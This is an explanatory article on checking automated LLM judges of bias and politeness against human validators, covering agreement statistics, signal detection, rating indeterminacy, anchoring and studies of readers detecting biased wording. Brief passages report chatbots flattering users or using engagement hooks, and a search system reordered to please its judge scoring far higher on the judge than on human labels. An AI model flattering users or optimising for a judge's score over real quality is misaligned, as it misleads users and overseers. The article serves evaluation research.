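# Can people detect bias and impoliteness in model-generated text? Human ratings as a check on automated judges

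## What human validators do and how their ratings are scored

An automated judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or labels text produced by a model. Researchers also call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers rely on such judges because a chatbot in use produces far more text than people can read, and because no mechanical test exists for fairness or courtesy. Judges make mistakes, so developers have people, called validators, rate a sample of the same text and then compare the two sets of ratings. Developers learn little from the comparison unless the validators can recognise bias or rudeness.

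### One case from start to finish

Take a broadband company whose model answers 40,000 customer messages a week. The company worries that some replies treat customers unfairly and that others are rude, so it sets up a second model as the judge. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the general recipe as

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

where $x$ is the text under evaluation, $C$ is the context (instructions, perhaps some examples), $\oplus$ is whatever way of joining them the developer picks, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the verdict that comes out. Here $x$ is a customer's message with the model's reply. $C$ asks for a yes or no on bias and a politeness score from 1 (rude) to 5 (courteous). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide, has a similar example: a frustrated customer wants a refund, a model grader checks whether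 the agent showed empathy, and a separate check of the system's records confirms that the refund went through.

Next the company draws its validation set, say 200 replies. Published validation sets range from a few dozen items to a few hundred. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) calibrates a judge of harm, inappropriate communication and empathy on 36 items, each rated by five people. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) uses 198 answers, a 5% sample. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which studies how models respond to users who disagree with them, uses 320. Both larger samples are stratified, meaning they include every domain and type of question.

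Then people rate the replies. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends a randomised, blinded test, sample texts that show raters what a 1, a 3 and an 8 out of 10 look like, a pass/fail threshold beside the numerical score, and a consensus vote where several people rate the same text. For checking a judge, the blinding that matters most is that validators cannot see its verdicts or one another's. *Tiny Moves* (2026), a study of how models refine hypotheses, enforced this throughout. (A label that a person sees first can pull their own rating towards it, an effect that psychologists call anchoring.)

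Finally, the company calibrates the judge by comparing its ratings with the validators' and changing its prompt or pass mark where they differ. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* gave the judge the human ratings and the raters' written reasons as reference examples, then tested it on held-out items against the mean of the five raters. OpenAI advises developers to scale up once the judge is faster, cheaper and consistently agrees with human annotations. After that, the judge rates everything and people do spot checks.

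Both companies' guides treat human ratings as the standard. Anthropic lists "gold standard quality" among the strengths of human graders. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models of the time with human annotations on 20 datasets. They also recommend checking model judges against people on each task, but caution that people and models may agree because similar biases affect both, in which case the human ratings need checking too.

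### What counts as biased, and what counts as polite

The word "bias" has two meanings in this literature. A biased text treats a group, or one side of a question, unfairly. Judge bias is a systematic error in the judge's scores, which may have nothing to do with groups. OpenAI warns that judges tend to rate longer answers higher and that the order of two answers can affect which one wins. For example, the broadband company's judge could be fair to every customer and still give a padded apology a 5 and a short, courteous one a 3.

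Biased text takes several forms. These examples are invented.

- **Loaded words.** "Your repair is late because union agitators walked out." The phrase "technicians are on strike" gives the same information without taking a side.
- **Presupposition.** "The regulator has now realised that our prices are fair." The verb takes the fairness for granted, so the sentence never openly makes the claim.
- **Stereotype.** To a customer who mentions being 71: "You may want to ask a grandchild to help with the router settings."
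- **Unequal treatment.** Emily and Jamal send the same complaint. Emily gets a refund form, and Jamal gets a request for proof of purchase. Either reply looks fine alone.

The terms for bias in wording come largely from *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, in which Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky studied edits that Wikipedia editors had made to remove bias from articles. They call loaded or one-sided wording *framing bias*. Their other category, *epistemological bias*, covers presupposition and other devices that subtly raise or lower the credibility of a claim, such as "claimed" where "stated" would do. In a sample of 100 edits, 57% dealt with framing bias and 43% with epistemological bias. Whether a sentence has epistemological bias depends on facts outside it. "Realised" is harmless if everyone accepts that the prices are fair, so a validator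 who doesn't know whether that is disputed cannot rate the sentence from its wording alone.

Work on politeness mostly starts from the theory of Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, which turns on *face*, a person's public self-image. Requests and criticisms threaten face. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, use the theory's four strategies for such moments. Suppose that the company's model has to ask for a receipt:

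- **Bald on-record** is plain and direct: "Send the receipt."
- **Positive politeness** affirms the listener: "You're nearly there! Pop the receipt over and we'll get this sorted together."
- **Negative politeness** plays down the imposition: "Sorry to trouble you, but could you possibly send the receipt?"
- **Off-record** politeness hints: "Refunds tend to go faster when there is a receipt on file."

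The appropriate politeness strategy depends on the two parties' power relation, their social distance and the size of the request. A validator who sees the reply without the customer's message therefore lacks some of the information they need to judge the reply's politeness.

Jonathan Culpeper defines rudeness as an attack on face, which is more than a lack of courtesy. "Send the receipt" isn't polite, but it attacks nobody, whereas "The page says 'receipt required' in large letters, did you not read it?" is an attack. On a scale from 1 to 5, a validator has to decide whether "Send the receipt" should get a 3 or a 1, and two sensible people could differ.

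*No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) combines the two theories in a corpus of 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. Its annotators agreed closely on which category each prompt belonged to (a kappa of 0.83, on the scale explained below). But annotators who share a definition can agree even if the definition is wrong, so their agreement doesn't show that the categories match the theory. For instance, the paper's example of positive politeness begins "Could you please help me understand". In Brown and Levinson's terms, this looks more like negative politeness, because turning a request into a question is a standard way to soften an imposition.

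### Noticing a fault and confirming one

The company can ask its validators to rate each reply's overall quality and comment on anything wrong. This tests *unprompted detection*, which is noticing a fault without being told which fault to look for. The company can instead use a *cued check*, which asks about a specific fault, such as "Does this reply treat the customer unfairly because of age? Yes or no." A validator who is checking whether the router instructions are correct may miss the remark about the grandchild, but object to it immediately when a question mentions age.

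Researchers often validate automated judges with cued checks, in which annotators are told what fault to look for. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of harmful social behaviour in chatbots, such as flattery and claims to have feelings. Six annotators each labelled 30 responses, confirming or denying one named violation in each. They agreed with the judge on 86.7% of comparisons and with each other on 88.9%. A follow-up study of 180 more responses gave annotators the same rubric text as the judge. The agreement rates from the first study are decent evidence that the judge applies the rubric much as people do, but they don't show whether somebody chatting with the model would notice the flattery.

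Recasens and colleagues gave people a task that falls between the two. Paid online workers saw Wikipedia's definition of a biased statement, two examples, and then ten sentences under the title "Find the biased word!" The workers knew every sentence was biased and only had to find the biased word. Because the test included no unbiased sentences, it could not measure how often people would wrongly call one biased.

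Validators can be blinded and cued at the same time. The two researchers who classified rewritten messages for Li and colleagues did not know which strategy each rewrite was meant to show, but they did know the four possible strategies. What validators know about the situation also matters. The politeness judge in that study matched the human label on 91% of the 43 items where both researchers agreed, but on only 70% of 135 items from an older dataset, where it identified 1 of 14 off-record remarks. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the older labels, because those annotators knew the speaker's true opinion when they labelled feedback such as "It was interesting", which is harder to classify from the words alone.

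### Measures of accuracy and agreement

Suppose the company plants 40 biased replies among 160 sound ones and knows which are which. *Sensitivity* is the share of the biased replies that a validator flags, and *specificity* is the share of the sound replies that the validator passes. The same measures work for software. Li and colleagues constructed 315 rewrites, deliberately altering the meaning in some, and found that their automatic filter for altered meaning had a sensitivity of 0.996 and a specificity of 0.978.

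Ordinary replies come without a key, so researchers fall back on agreement. Raw percentages mislead when one answer dominates: if a judge and a validator each pass 95% of replies at random, they will agree on about 90.5% of them. *Cohen's kappa* takes this out. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives the formula:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the proportion of items on which two raters agree, and $P_e$ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

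If the judge and a validator each flag 10 of the 200 replies, but only 2 of those are the same, they agree on 184 of the 200, or 92%. $P_e$ is 0.905, so kappa is only 0.16. If each had flagged 100 replies and they had disagreed on the same number, 16, $P_e$ would be 0.5 and kappa 0.84. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* reports kappas just below zero (−0.01 and −0.02) for violations so rare that the judge and the people agreed nearly all the time. Statisticians call a low kappa despite high agreement the prevalence paradox, and a company whose model is seldom biased will encounter it.

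Raw agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. OpenAI states in its guide that strong judges, such as GPT-4.1 (now an old model), reach over 80% agreement with human preferences. For a choice between two answers, chance agreement is about 50%, so 80% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.6. If each rater flags a fault in one reply out of twenty, 80% agreement would be worse than chance.

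*Krippendorff's alpha*, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement, but it works with any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings. It is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the disagreement among the raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all their ratings were randomly shuffled. Every mismatch counts the same for yes/no labels, but for politeness scores the researcher can make a 1 against a 5 count for more than a 4 against a 5. Two relatives of Cohen's kappa each offer one of these features. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and Fleiss' kappa takes more than two raters. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) uses both.

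For graded scores, many researchers prefer *Spearman's rank correlation* (ρ), which compares the order in which two raters place the replies and ignores the level of the scores. A judge that scores every reply exactly one point above the validator gets a perfect ρ of 1. But if the company blocks every reply scored below 3, that judge would let through replies the validator scored 2. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports kappa on pass/fail items and ρ on 1-to-5 scores within the same validation.

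Averaging the human scores first also raises measured agreement, probably because it smooths out the noise in each person's scores. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, the judge's correlation with the average of three human scores was 0.557 for how technical an answer was and 0.423 for how helpful it was, both higher than the agreement between individual annotators.

Because perfect agreement on qualities like bias and impoliteness is unlikely, studies usually compare the automated judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) makes this comparison for ideological framing, using a panel of three automated judges and three human annotators, and reports a correlation (r) between scores.

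| Validation | Items rated by people | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, first study | 90 | κ = 0.71 | κ = 0.76 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, one of its labels | 320 (100 of them by two people) | κ = 0.52 | κ = 0.54 |
| *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* | 100 pairs | κ = 0.60 to 0.70 | κ = 0.62 |
| *Framing the Narrative* | 200 | r = 0.85 (median of each group) | r = 0.77 |

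Judges do well by this measure, but it is relative. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* interprets a kappa of 0.52 beside 0.54 to mean that the judge and the people find the distinction about equally hard. Pooled figures can also hide weak spots. In the follow-up by Huang and colleagues, two people agreed on 90% of the flattery cases, while three judges agreed with people on only 65% to 70%. A fault that the judge and the people both miss counts as agreement in every row.

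### Two validators who see equally well

In the earlier set of 200 replies with 40 planted faults, Validator A flags 60% of the biased replies and 5% of the sound ones. Validator B flags 85% of the biased replies and 20% of the sound ones. B seems better at catching bias, and A seems more careful.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists took over from work on radar, pulls apart two things that these percentages mix together. It assumes that every reply leaves the reader with some impression, weak or strong, that something is off. Biased replies leave a stronger impression on average, but the bell curves for biased and sound replies overlap. The reader says "biased" whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is *d-prime*:

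$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the sensitivity, the false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity, and $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For A this gives 0.253 − (−1.645) = 1.90, and for B it gives 1.036 − (−0.842) = 1.88. The two discriminate equally well, and B is simply readier to say "biased". (Textbooks call this readiness "response bias". "Threshold" is safer here, where "bias" already has two meanings.)

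Because their thresholds differ, A flags 32 of the 200 replies and B flags 66, so the company would think its model twice as biased if it hired B instead of A. If their errors are independent, A and B agree on 73% of replies, for a kappa of about 0.30, and a manager might well conclude that one of them can't recognize bias. Using a common threshold would raise kappa only slightly. Two validators like A would reach only 0.36, because each misses 40% of the biased replies and they mostly miss different ones.

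Human validators can differ widely in how often they flag problems. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, five annotators judged whether outputs stayed within scope, and the number each marked "Below Target" ranged from 1 to 13 out of 30. In Li and colleagues' study, the two researchers agreed well on politeness strategy (κ = 0.77) but hardly at all on whether a rewrite had kept the original meaning (κ = 0.14), because one of them flagged far more losses. Different thresholds may explain both the range and the low agreement on meaning. But neither set of items had an answer key, so we can't compute d-prime, and the annotator who marked 13 outputs may be better than the others at telling good outputs from bad or may just object more readily.

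## Four views of human ratings as a check on automated judges

Suppose one of the broadband company's validators gives "Send the receipt" a 3 for politeness, another gives it a 1, and the automated judge gives it a 3. The company has no answer key. It could decide that the judge is doing about as well as can be expected, that one of the validators answered without having an opinion, that 3 and 1 are both correct, or that it can't tell until it knows what the validators saw on their screens. Researchers defend versions of all four readings, and each implies a different way to check a judge.

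### Human ratings as the standard

On one view, the tone of a text, and perhaps its fairness, depends on how people take it. Politeness seems to differ in this way from temperature, which a thermometer can measure correctly even when everyone in the room misjudges it. If no customer who understood the situation would ever take a reply as rude, it is hard to say what would make it rude. Asking people is then the measurement itself, and an automated judge is good to the extent that it reproduces their answers. Bavaresco and colleagues start from a similar premise, that for many language tasks the most informative evaluation is to ask people about the output.

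Bavaresco and colleagues base their advice to check a judge on each task on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items. They gave the models the annotators' original instructions where these were available. GPT-4o, among the strongest models of the time, reached a kappa of 0.84 with people on one test of instruction following, but averaged only 0.28 over all the datasets with yes/no or category labels. On one set of safety ratings its kappa was −0.24, which is worse than chance. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute the poor safety results partly to guardrails, which led models to refuse or to explain instead of answering. But they replaced each missing answer with a random label, which pulls kappa towards zero, so refusals alone can't explain a figure well below zero.

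Those models and their scores are now out of date, but the differences in scores between tasks still matter. A developer who has validated a judge on instruction following still knows little about whether it can recognise bias.

The standard also depends on who the raters are. Every model in JUDGE-BENCH that gave graded scores correlated better with non-experts than with experts, so the broadband company's judge might agree more with crowd workers than with trained linguists. On the safety dataset where GPT-4o did badly, a single human rater's kappa with the combined label of all the raters was only 0.27.

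*EUDAIMONIA*, the benchmark of harmful social behaviour in chatbots, follows the usual practice of comparing the judge's agreement with humans to the agreement among humans. In the first study by Huang and colleagues, the judge (Claude Opus 4.6) came close to the human level, with a kappa of 0.71 against 0.76. In the follow-up, the figures were 0.65 and 0.73. These are pooled figures, and in the first study kappa between the judge and individual annotators ranged from 0.43 to 0.86, though on only 30 responses each.

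The same project contains a good argument for having human ratings at all. Huang and colleagues tried GPT-5.4 as a second judge, and the two models disagreed badly about "engagement hooks", meaning tactics that keep a user chatting. GPT-5.4 flagged 79.3% of the responses checked for them and Claude flagged 49.3%. Nothing in those two numbers tells a developer which judge to use. The annotators, however, agreed with each other on 95% of the hooks they labelled, with Claude on 82.5% and with GPT-5.4 on 57.5%, which settles the matter in Claude's favour if the annotators are right. (The contest wasn't quite even. Huang and colleagues had rewritten their rubrics until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading, and GPT-5.4 then received wording tuned to another model.)

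### Ratings from people who hold no view

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that a rating always reflects an opinion. They mainly address reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. They extend the argument to automated judges, because checking these judges against human ratings also assumes that the ratings measure something stable.

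The idea comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave answers that barely correlated. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them from three other kinds of answer. *Genuine preferences* tend to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings. People form *constructed preferences* on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. *Measurement artefacts* result from problems such as misreading the task.

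Ghafouri and colleagues took their evidence from PRISM, a dataset of human scores from 0 to 100. They selected 44 cases in which one person had scored the identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, including one in which an annotator scored a "Hello" and the model's routine greeting in return at 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, such as when a different annotator gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model both an 87 and a 54. Because the cases were selected for being inconsistent, these proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The classification also depends partly on the content of the exchange, since a greeting counts as a non-attitude because it offers little to have a preference about.

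In a second dataset, PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful two equivalent but differently worded requests were. Their two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and differed by more than 30 in 16.7%.

The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The gap may arise partly because someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a company can't avoid the problem by hiring annotators with particular characteristics.

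A validator and an automated judge can agree even when their ratings don't measure politeness. Suppose the company asks how polite "Your router has restarted" is. A validator with no opinion still has to enter a number, and picks 4 because most replies get a 4. The judge also returns 4. Kappa corrects for agreement that comes only from both raters' habit of giving 4s, but not for agreement that comes from a shared irrelevant cue. If the validator, lacking a better basis, rates longer replies higher and the judge does too, their kappa will be high but will show only that both respond to length.

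Retesting identifies validators who have no settled view, and Ghafouri and colleagues think that even a small set of repeated items would help. The broadband company could include 20 of its 200 replies twice. But retesting doesn't reveal when validators define a term differently. Someone who always takes "polite" to mean "friendly" will pass every retest, even if a colleague takes it to mean "deferential".

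Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain inconsistent ratings, because the inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and type of content. They still think human ratings work when raters share an understanding of what they are rating, already hold views about it, and use a form that doesn't distort those views. An outright insult presumably meets all three conditions, but a request like "Send the receipt" may not.

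### Several correct ratings for one text

A validator who hesitates between 3 and 1 may be confident that either score is reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where one rater can regard more than one rating of the same item as correct. They trace it to *ambiguous* items, which are missing context, and *vague* tasks, which don't fully define the property being rated. An earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024), gives "stereotype" as an example of a vague concept.

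The remark about asking a grandchild to help with the router is hard to rate for two reasons. The customer may have mentioned a grandchild who set the router up, which a rater who sees only the remark wouldn't know. Even if raters see the whole conversation, the instructions may not make clear whether a well-meant assumption about age counts as bias.

Most validation tasks use *forced choice*, in which the rater must pick one option. Guerdan and colleagues would rather collect a *response set*, meaning every option the rater considers reasonable. For a yes/no question about bias, let $\theta_Y$ be the share of validators who think only "yes" is reasonable and $\theta_{YN}$ the share who think both answers are. If $f$ is the chance that someone in the second group picks "yes" when forced, then

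$$P(\text{yes}) = \theta_Y + f\,\theta_{YN}$$

The company observes only the left-hand side of the equation, the validators' forced choices. A panel in which half the validators are sure the remark is biased and half are sure it isn't produces 50% "yes". So does a panel in which everybody finds both answers reasonable and tosses a coin, even though its members don't disagree. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the task is *fully specified*, which means that every possible response set has its own option. Adding validators doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 50% more precise.

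For a yes/no question, an easy remedy is to add a "could be either" option and tell validators when to use it. A five-point politeness scale has 31 possible response sets, so it makes more sense to let validators tick every score they would accept.

Response sets also let the company decide how to treat doubtful cases, for example by blocking any reply that at least 30% of validators think could reasonably count as biased. With forced choice, each validator settles these cases privately. Guerdan and colleagues argue that whoever uses the judge should decide how to treat them. They add that people and models may settle doubtful cases differently even when they identify the same answers as reasonable, which can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge.

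Their work belongs to a movement in language research, often called *perspectivism*, that treats disagreement between annotators as information to keep. Its weakness as a check on judges is that a validator who accepts too many scores can make any judge look good. If someone ticks all five scores for every reply, any score the judge gives will be among them.

### What validators see before they rate

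The remaining view mainly emphasizes procedure. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) list more than a dozen "tropes", or recurring ways model-based evaluation goes wrong, and give a test and a safeguard for each. They study search engines, where judges score how relevant a document is to a query, but several of the tropes apply to any judge.

One trope is the *rubber-stamp effect*, which can arise when a validator sees the judge's label and has to confirm or correct it. Citing earlier experiments, Dietz and colleagues warn that people in this position tend to accept the model's label even when it is plainly wrong, and that fatigue strengthens this tendency. The agreement rate then rises because the validators are copying the judge. Another trope, *black-box labelling*, occurs when a label reduces a complicated judgement to one number, so that nobody can tell afterwards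 why a reply got a 2.

Their own experiment shows why independence matters. Umbrela is a tool that prompts a model to grade search results. On 60 systems from a 2024 evaluation campaign, Umbrela's grades and human assessors' grades ranked about 8% of system pairs differently. Dietz and colleagues then had Umbrela reorder each system's results and scored the systems again, and the share rose to 18%. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 on Umbrela's grades, but between 0.68 and 0.72 on the human labels. The reordering had also improved the systems by the human measure, but by much less than Umbrela's scores suggested. The broadband company would run the same risk if it trained its model on its judge's scores, and validators who copied those scores could not warn the company.

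Dietz and colleagues suggest detecting rubber-stamping by comparing labels that people produced alone with labels that they only verified. As a safeguard, they would plant wrong labels among the judge's verdicts and reward annotators for finding them. Planted errors also provide an answer key, which ordinary validation lacks. If the company reverses the judge's verdict on 10 clear-cut replies and the validators correct 4 of them, it has a rough measure of how closely they are reading.

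The simplest way to keep ratings independent is for people to commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a later essay from Dietz's university, the University of New Hampshire, accepts that this removes anchoring but finds it unsatisfactory too. Without support, validators have to reduce a long response and a complex rubric to one number, and they interpret the rubric differently. They also revise their criteria as they go, because some occur to them only after they see certain outputs. The essay proposes that experts first decide which pieces of information a good answer needs, and that the model then searches the outputs for them.

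That division of labour suits search, where an answer either contains a fact or doesn't. It might also work for some forms of bias. A validator could write a rule that replies must not assume older customers need help, and the judge could check for replies that break it. Courtesy seems harder to turn into a list. And a list of faults written by experts can't show whether ordinary readers would notice them.

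### Where the views fit together

All of these researchers want to keep people involved, though even Bavaresco and colleagues allow that the annotators may need checking. Dietz and colleagues define a valid evaluator as one whose measurements match human intuition and reflect usefulness to real people, which is close to treating human ratings as the standard. Guerdan and colleagues still compare automated judges with people, but they use fuller answers from the human raters, and their model has a separate term for simple rater mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues treat disagreement as diversity once they have reason to think the opinions are real.

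The company could meet most of these demands at once by having its validators rate replies before seeing the judge's verdict, tick every score they would accept, and rate a few replies twice. This would take more work than having them rate each reply once and tick a single score.

The views conflict over what the results mean. For example, one annotator gave the answer about Kanye West an 87 and later a 54. Ghafouri and colleagues think the person saw the answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other, and they count the scores as weak evidence. Guerdan and colleagues' framework allows another reading, that the person considers both ratings correct but the form accepted only one. Asking annotators on two separate days for all the ratings they find acceptable would help to decide between these readings. Someone with a settled view should give roughly the same set both times, and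 someone who is improvising probably won't.

### Four questions that divide them

Treating human ratings as the standard assumes that readers notice bias. If validators overlook a presupposition such as "the regulator has now realised", a judge that correctly flags it will get a lower kappa. A defender might reply that bias no reader notices does no harm. That is plausible for rudeness, which offends only if someone notices it, but much less plausible for bias. A presupposition can influence readers precisely because they don't question it, and Jamal has to find his proof of purchase whether or not anyone compares his reply with Emily's.

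Agreement among readers on politeness matters to all four views, but a low kappa supports different conclusions depending on its cause. Ghafouri and colleagues would want to know whether each person agrees with their own earlier ratings. Guerdan and colleagues would want to know whether the scores each validator finds acceptable overlap, since validators who answer 2 and 3 may each have been willing to give the other's score. High agreement would weaken both objections, unless the validators had all learned the same convention from the instructions.

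Ratings may also depend on what validators see as they rate. Developers can keep the low-effort workflow of confirming and correcting the judge's labels if people rate much the same with the label on the screen as without it. But if seeing the label shifts ratings toward it, the agreement rate partly measures that influence. Instructions, worked examples and the mix of items in the validation set could also influence ratings in ways that are harder to notice.

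The last dispute is about how to correct validators' errors. Averaging works well when errors are independent and not too frequent. If five validators each catch 60% of biased replies, and their misses are unrelated, a majority vote catches 68%. If each catches only 40%, the vote catches 32%, which is worse than any single validator. Averaging doesn't remove misses that all the validators share.

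Statistical models can do more than a simple vote. For instance, a Bradley–Terry model, which turns choices between pairs into scores, can include an extra parameter for each annotator's habits. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models can represent a good deal of inconsistency, but not that one noise model can treat a rating with no opinion behind it like a rating that depends on context. Guerdan and colleagues also prove that no formula can recover from forced choices what the form never recorded. A correction may therefore need evidence beyond the ratings, such as repeated items, planted errors or response sets.

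## Whether readers notice biased wording

To test whether people notice biased wording, researchers need text that someone else has judged to be biased. In 2013, Recasens and colleagues found such text in disputes among Wikipedia's editors.

### The word the editor took out

Wikipedia requires a "neutral point of view" (NPOV), and editors can tag an article that seems to lack one. Recasens and colleagues collected 7,464 articles that had carried such a tag and compared all the past versions of each. Many changes, such as spelling fixes, had nothing to do with bias, so they kept only those where the editor's comment mentioned "POV" or "NPOV". One of these edits changed "McMansions" to "homes". The test used 230 sentences in which an editor had changed a single word, and the original word counted as the right answer.

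Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay, read each sentence and typed in the word they thought made it biased. Individual workers chose the editor's word 30% of the time, and the most popular of the ten answers matched it 37% of the time. A classifier trained on earlier edits, which used word lists and grammatical clues, chose it 34% of the time. The table also gives the share of sentences where the editor's word was among the top two or three choices.

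| | Top choice | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, answers pooled | 37% | 50% | 59% |
| Classifier | 34% | 47% | 59% |
| Wikipedia's list of words to avoid | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Random choice | 2% | 8% | 9% |

The workers did far better than chance, so they detected some of the bias. But seven in ten of their answers were wrong, even though they knew that every sentence contained a biased word. One worker commented that some of the biases "seemed very slight if existent at all".

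The editor's word may not be the only reasonable answer, though. Two workers picked the same word 41% of the time, but each picked the editor's word only 30% of the time, so at least one time in ten they agreed on a word the editor had left alone. In "Some Christians eschew orthodox theology", for example, the editor had replaced "orthodox", but the workers and the classifier picked "eschew". Their choice is understandable, because "eschew" sounds faintly disapproving. To see the bias in "orthodox", a reader has to know that the groups in question might dispute who counts as orthodox.

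Both the workers and the classifier had most trouble with words like this, which take one side of a particular controversy. The workers did better than the classifier on words that merely add force, such as "fantastic" in "fantastic reproductions". Some of their misses, then, probably came from not knowing the subject. The broadband company could have the same problem if its validators have never followed an industrial dispute and don't know which terms each side uses. (The classifier itself is long obsolete, but the human scores don't depend on it.)

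### Agreement on news sentences

Crowd workers judged whether each of 1,700 sentences from news articles on controversial topics was biased, a decision the Wikipedia test didn't require. In *Towards A Reliable Ground-Truth For Biased Language Detection*, Spinde, Krieger and Plank (2021) had people on Prolific, a rival platform to MTurk, relabel 100 of those sentences, which MTurk workers had already labelled. On average, about ten people labelled each sentence on MTurk and 13 on Prolific. This is still a cued check because readers are told to look for bias, but some of the sentences are neutral and readers don't know which.

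Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.101 on MTurk and 0.144 on Prolific. Spinde and colleagues cite 0.667 as the lowest value Krippendorff considered acceptable, and say no dataset of this kind came near it.

These values look close to random answering, but they are compatible with some real ability. Suppose that half the sentences are biased, that each worker is right with probability $p$ on biased and neutral sentences alike, and that the workers' mistakes are independent. Two workers then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, chance agreement is one half, and

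$$\alpha \approx (2p-1)^2$$

An alpha of 0.144 then corresponds to workers who are right about 69% of the time, and 0.667 to workers who are right about 91% of the time. A majority vote among eleven of the 69% workers would be right on about 91% of sentences. A developer who sees an alpha of 0.144 therefore can't conclude that nobody detects the bias, or that the majority vote is 91% accurate. The 91% figure assumes that every sentence has a correct answer and that workers make mistakes independently, but readers with similar knowledge and politics are likely to make quite a few of the same mistakes.

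Spinde and colleagues thought the crowd workers didn't understand the concept well enough. They wrote detailed instructions, and two annotators who already worked on media bias labeled all 1,700 sentences. Alpha rose to 0.419, which under the same assumptions means the annotators were right about 82% of the time.

This large gain in agreement may not reflect an equally large gain in accuracy. Two people who work in the same field and follow the same guidelines may agree partly because they have learned the same conventions, and the news sentences had no answer key to check their ratings against. Experienced annotators also still disagree. In a later project, described below, three researchers who had annotated media bias before marked individual biased words in short news statements. Their alpha was 0.47 for all three and 0.61 for the two most experienced. In a sentence about "a curdling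 economy", two marked "curdling" at first, and the third did so only after they had discussed it.

### What untrained readers miss

Those three researchers prepared an answer key for *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026). The paper's experiment was a cued check with 214 participants in the United States that counted both misses and false alarms.

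Everyone first read a short explanation of linguistic bias with examples. They then rated nine statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, most of them with a visual aid that indicated bias, political slant, emotion or trustworthiness. Finally, they read six statements about abortion with no aid and clicked on every word they considered biased. A control group did all this without any aid.

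The control group found 25% of the words in the expert key (their *recall*, which is sensitivity counted over words). 77% of the words they marked were also in the key (their *precision*). Across all participants, recall was 32%, precision was 76% and d-prime was 1.08, compared with a d-prime of about 1.9 for both imaginary validators in the broadband company's test. The better readers in the experiment found 50% to 60% of the words with few false alarms.

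The figures for the general public may be a little lower. Hinterreiter and colleagues excluded 12 people who rated the statements as biased but marked no words, and more than half of the sample had a four-year degree.

A validator can flag a biased reply without finding every biased word in it. If a reply contains three biased words and a validator has an independent 25% chance of spotting each, the chance of spotting at least one is 58%. Participants also rated how biased each statement was overall, and these ratings rose with the experts' assessment, which suggests that they sensed more bias than they could point to. A company may therefore get better answers by asking "Is this reply biased?" than "Which words are biased?", although it will learn less from them.

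But the readers may have been responding partly to emotional tone. Their ratings of how emotional and how biased a statement was had a rank correlation of 0.71. Emotion is a reasonable sign of bias in news about abortion, but it could mislead in both directions in customer service. A heated apology may treat everybody equally, while "You may want to ask a grandchild to help with the router settings" is calm and even kind but stereotypes older people.

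### When nobody has mentioned bias

All the participants so far had been looking for bias, but most people read a model's answer for another reason, such as to learn how to fix a router.

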